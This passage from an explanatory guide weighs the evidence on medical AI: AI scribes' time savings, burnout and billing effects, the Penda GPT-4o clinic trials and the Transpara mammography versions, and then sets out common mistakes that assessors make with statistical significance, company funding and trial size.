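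Health systems' own figures can be much smaller. The Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in northern California, reported in 2025 that AI scribes had saved 15,791 hours over about 2.58 million visits, or 22 seconds per visit. The 7,260 doctors who used the scribes saved an average of about two hours each in more than a year, although heavy users probably saved far more than occasional ones.

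Burnout figures are often more impressive. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), Olson and colleagues surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Some of that drop may reflect clinicians' optimism during their first month with a new tool, which a before-and-after study can't separate from the scribe's effect.

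Randomised trials are more reliable. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, doctors with Nabla reduced their time on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. For DAX Copilot, the reduction was 1.7%, with a confidence interval from 9.4% less time to 5.9% more.

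Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which dilutes these averages. If all of Nabla's saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used it, they saved about 32% of their writing time in those visits (9.5 ÷ 29.5). A hospital that bought Nabla for everyone should expect a saving closer to 9.5%, unless it persuaded doctors to use the product more. The doctors also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes.

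The best evidence on burnout comes from *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*, a 2025 trial at UW Health in Wisconsin. Afshar and colleagues gave 66 clinicians an AI scribe in random order, and burnout scores fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The clinicians knew when they had the scribe, which could have influenced their answers, but burnout is a feeling, so asking people is the only practical way to measure it.

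These are worthwhile benefits to clinicians, but neither trial was designed to find out whether patients' health improved. It might improve if doctors listen more carefully or make fewer mistakes when they are less tired, and it might get worse if a doctor signs a note with the wrong dose. Agweyu and colleagues cite a small Japanese trial in which notes drafted by AI and checked by clinicians were better than notes by clinicians alone, but their own trial shows that better records don't guarantee a measurable gain for patients.

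Patient satisfaction is a poor measure of health. In the first Penda study, patients whose clinician prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who got only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

US doctors can charge more for a visit if the note shows that it was more complex, so a scribe may also raise bills by recording details that a hurried doctor would leave out. Suppose a doctor has 4,000 visits a year, the scribe's notes move 5% of them up one billing level, and each of those brings in $40 more. The practice earns an extra $8,000 a year from insurers and patients, which could cover the cost of the software. The higher bills may be fair payment for work that doctors used to leave unrecorded, or they may reflect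 conditions that a doctor mentioned but didn't treat. Comparing a sample of notes with recordings of the visits would help show which.

In a 2025 report on AI in health systems, the Peterson Health Technology Institute concluded that AI scribes appeared to reduce burnout but that their financial effects were still unclear. A hospital that advertises a return on its investment in scribes should therefore say whether the money came from saved time, extra appointments or higher bills.

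"AI note-taking improves care" is **supported for a narrower claim**: "Some AI note-takers modestly reduce the time doctors spend writing notes, and doctors who use them report less burnout." If a company says its AI note-taker makes patients healthier but cites only time savings or surveys of doctors, the claim about patients is **unsourced**.

### Mistakes that assessors make

A common mistake among people who check claims for a living is to demand a trial that measures deaths when the company has made only a modest claim. Suppose 3.0 in every 1,000 women would die of breast cancer over ten years with ordinary screening, and AI would reduce that to 2.7. By the sample-size formula for two death rates, a trial would need about 495,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than nine times the size of MASAI's groups. A screening programme that is short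 of radiologists can reasonably adopt AI on the evidence that it finds at least as many cancers with fewer readings.

A trial of an old version can make the current product look better or worse than it is. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of what appears to be the same product on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. A critic who judges the current product by version 1.7 may therefore underrate it on cancers found at screening but be right about interval cancers. A company that advertises a new version with an old version's trial should at least show that the new one does as well on the same images.

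Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. Agweyu and colleagues call their result "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". A better model might give better advice, but clinicians wouldn't necessarily follow it more often. They fully followed fewer than one in five of the sampled red warnings.

Company funding is a reason to read a study closely and to look for another one, but some assessors stop reading when they see it. An assessor who dismissed the first Penda study because OpenAI paid for it would have missed two findings. One was that diagnoses and treatment plans were rated better with AI. A later trial found the same, and although it shared three researchers with the first study, it had a different funder and a different panel of doctors. The other finding, which OpenAI itself reported, was that patients' recovery hadn't clearly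 improved.

The most common mistake may be reading "not statistically significant" as "no effect". Even careful researchers' wording can encourage it. According to the summary of the later Penda trial, AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure", but the trial's data are compatible with it cutting the odds by almost half. The rest of that sentence, that any benefit is probably modest, is a better description. In the Los Angeles trial, the result for DAX Copilot is compatible with a saving almost as large as Nabla's, so it would be wrong to report that one scribe works and the other doesn't.

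ScreenPoint makes the opposite mistake in its headline, which presents a 12% difference that could be due to chance as an established reduction. Giving the whole range avoids both errors. For the later Penda trial, an assessor could write: "The study found no clear difference. With AI, there could be anywhere from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more."
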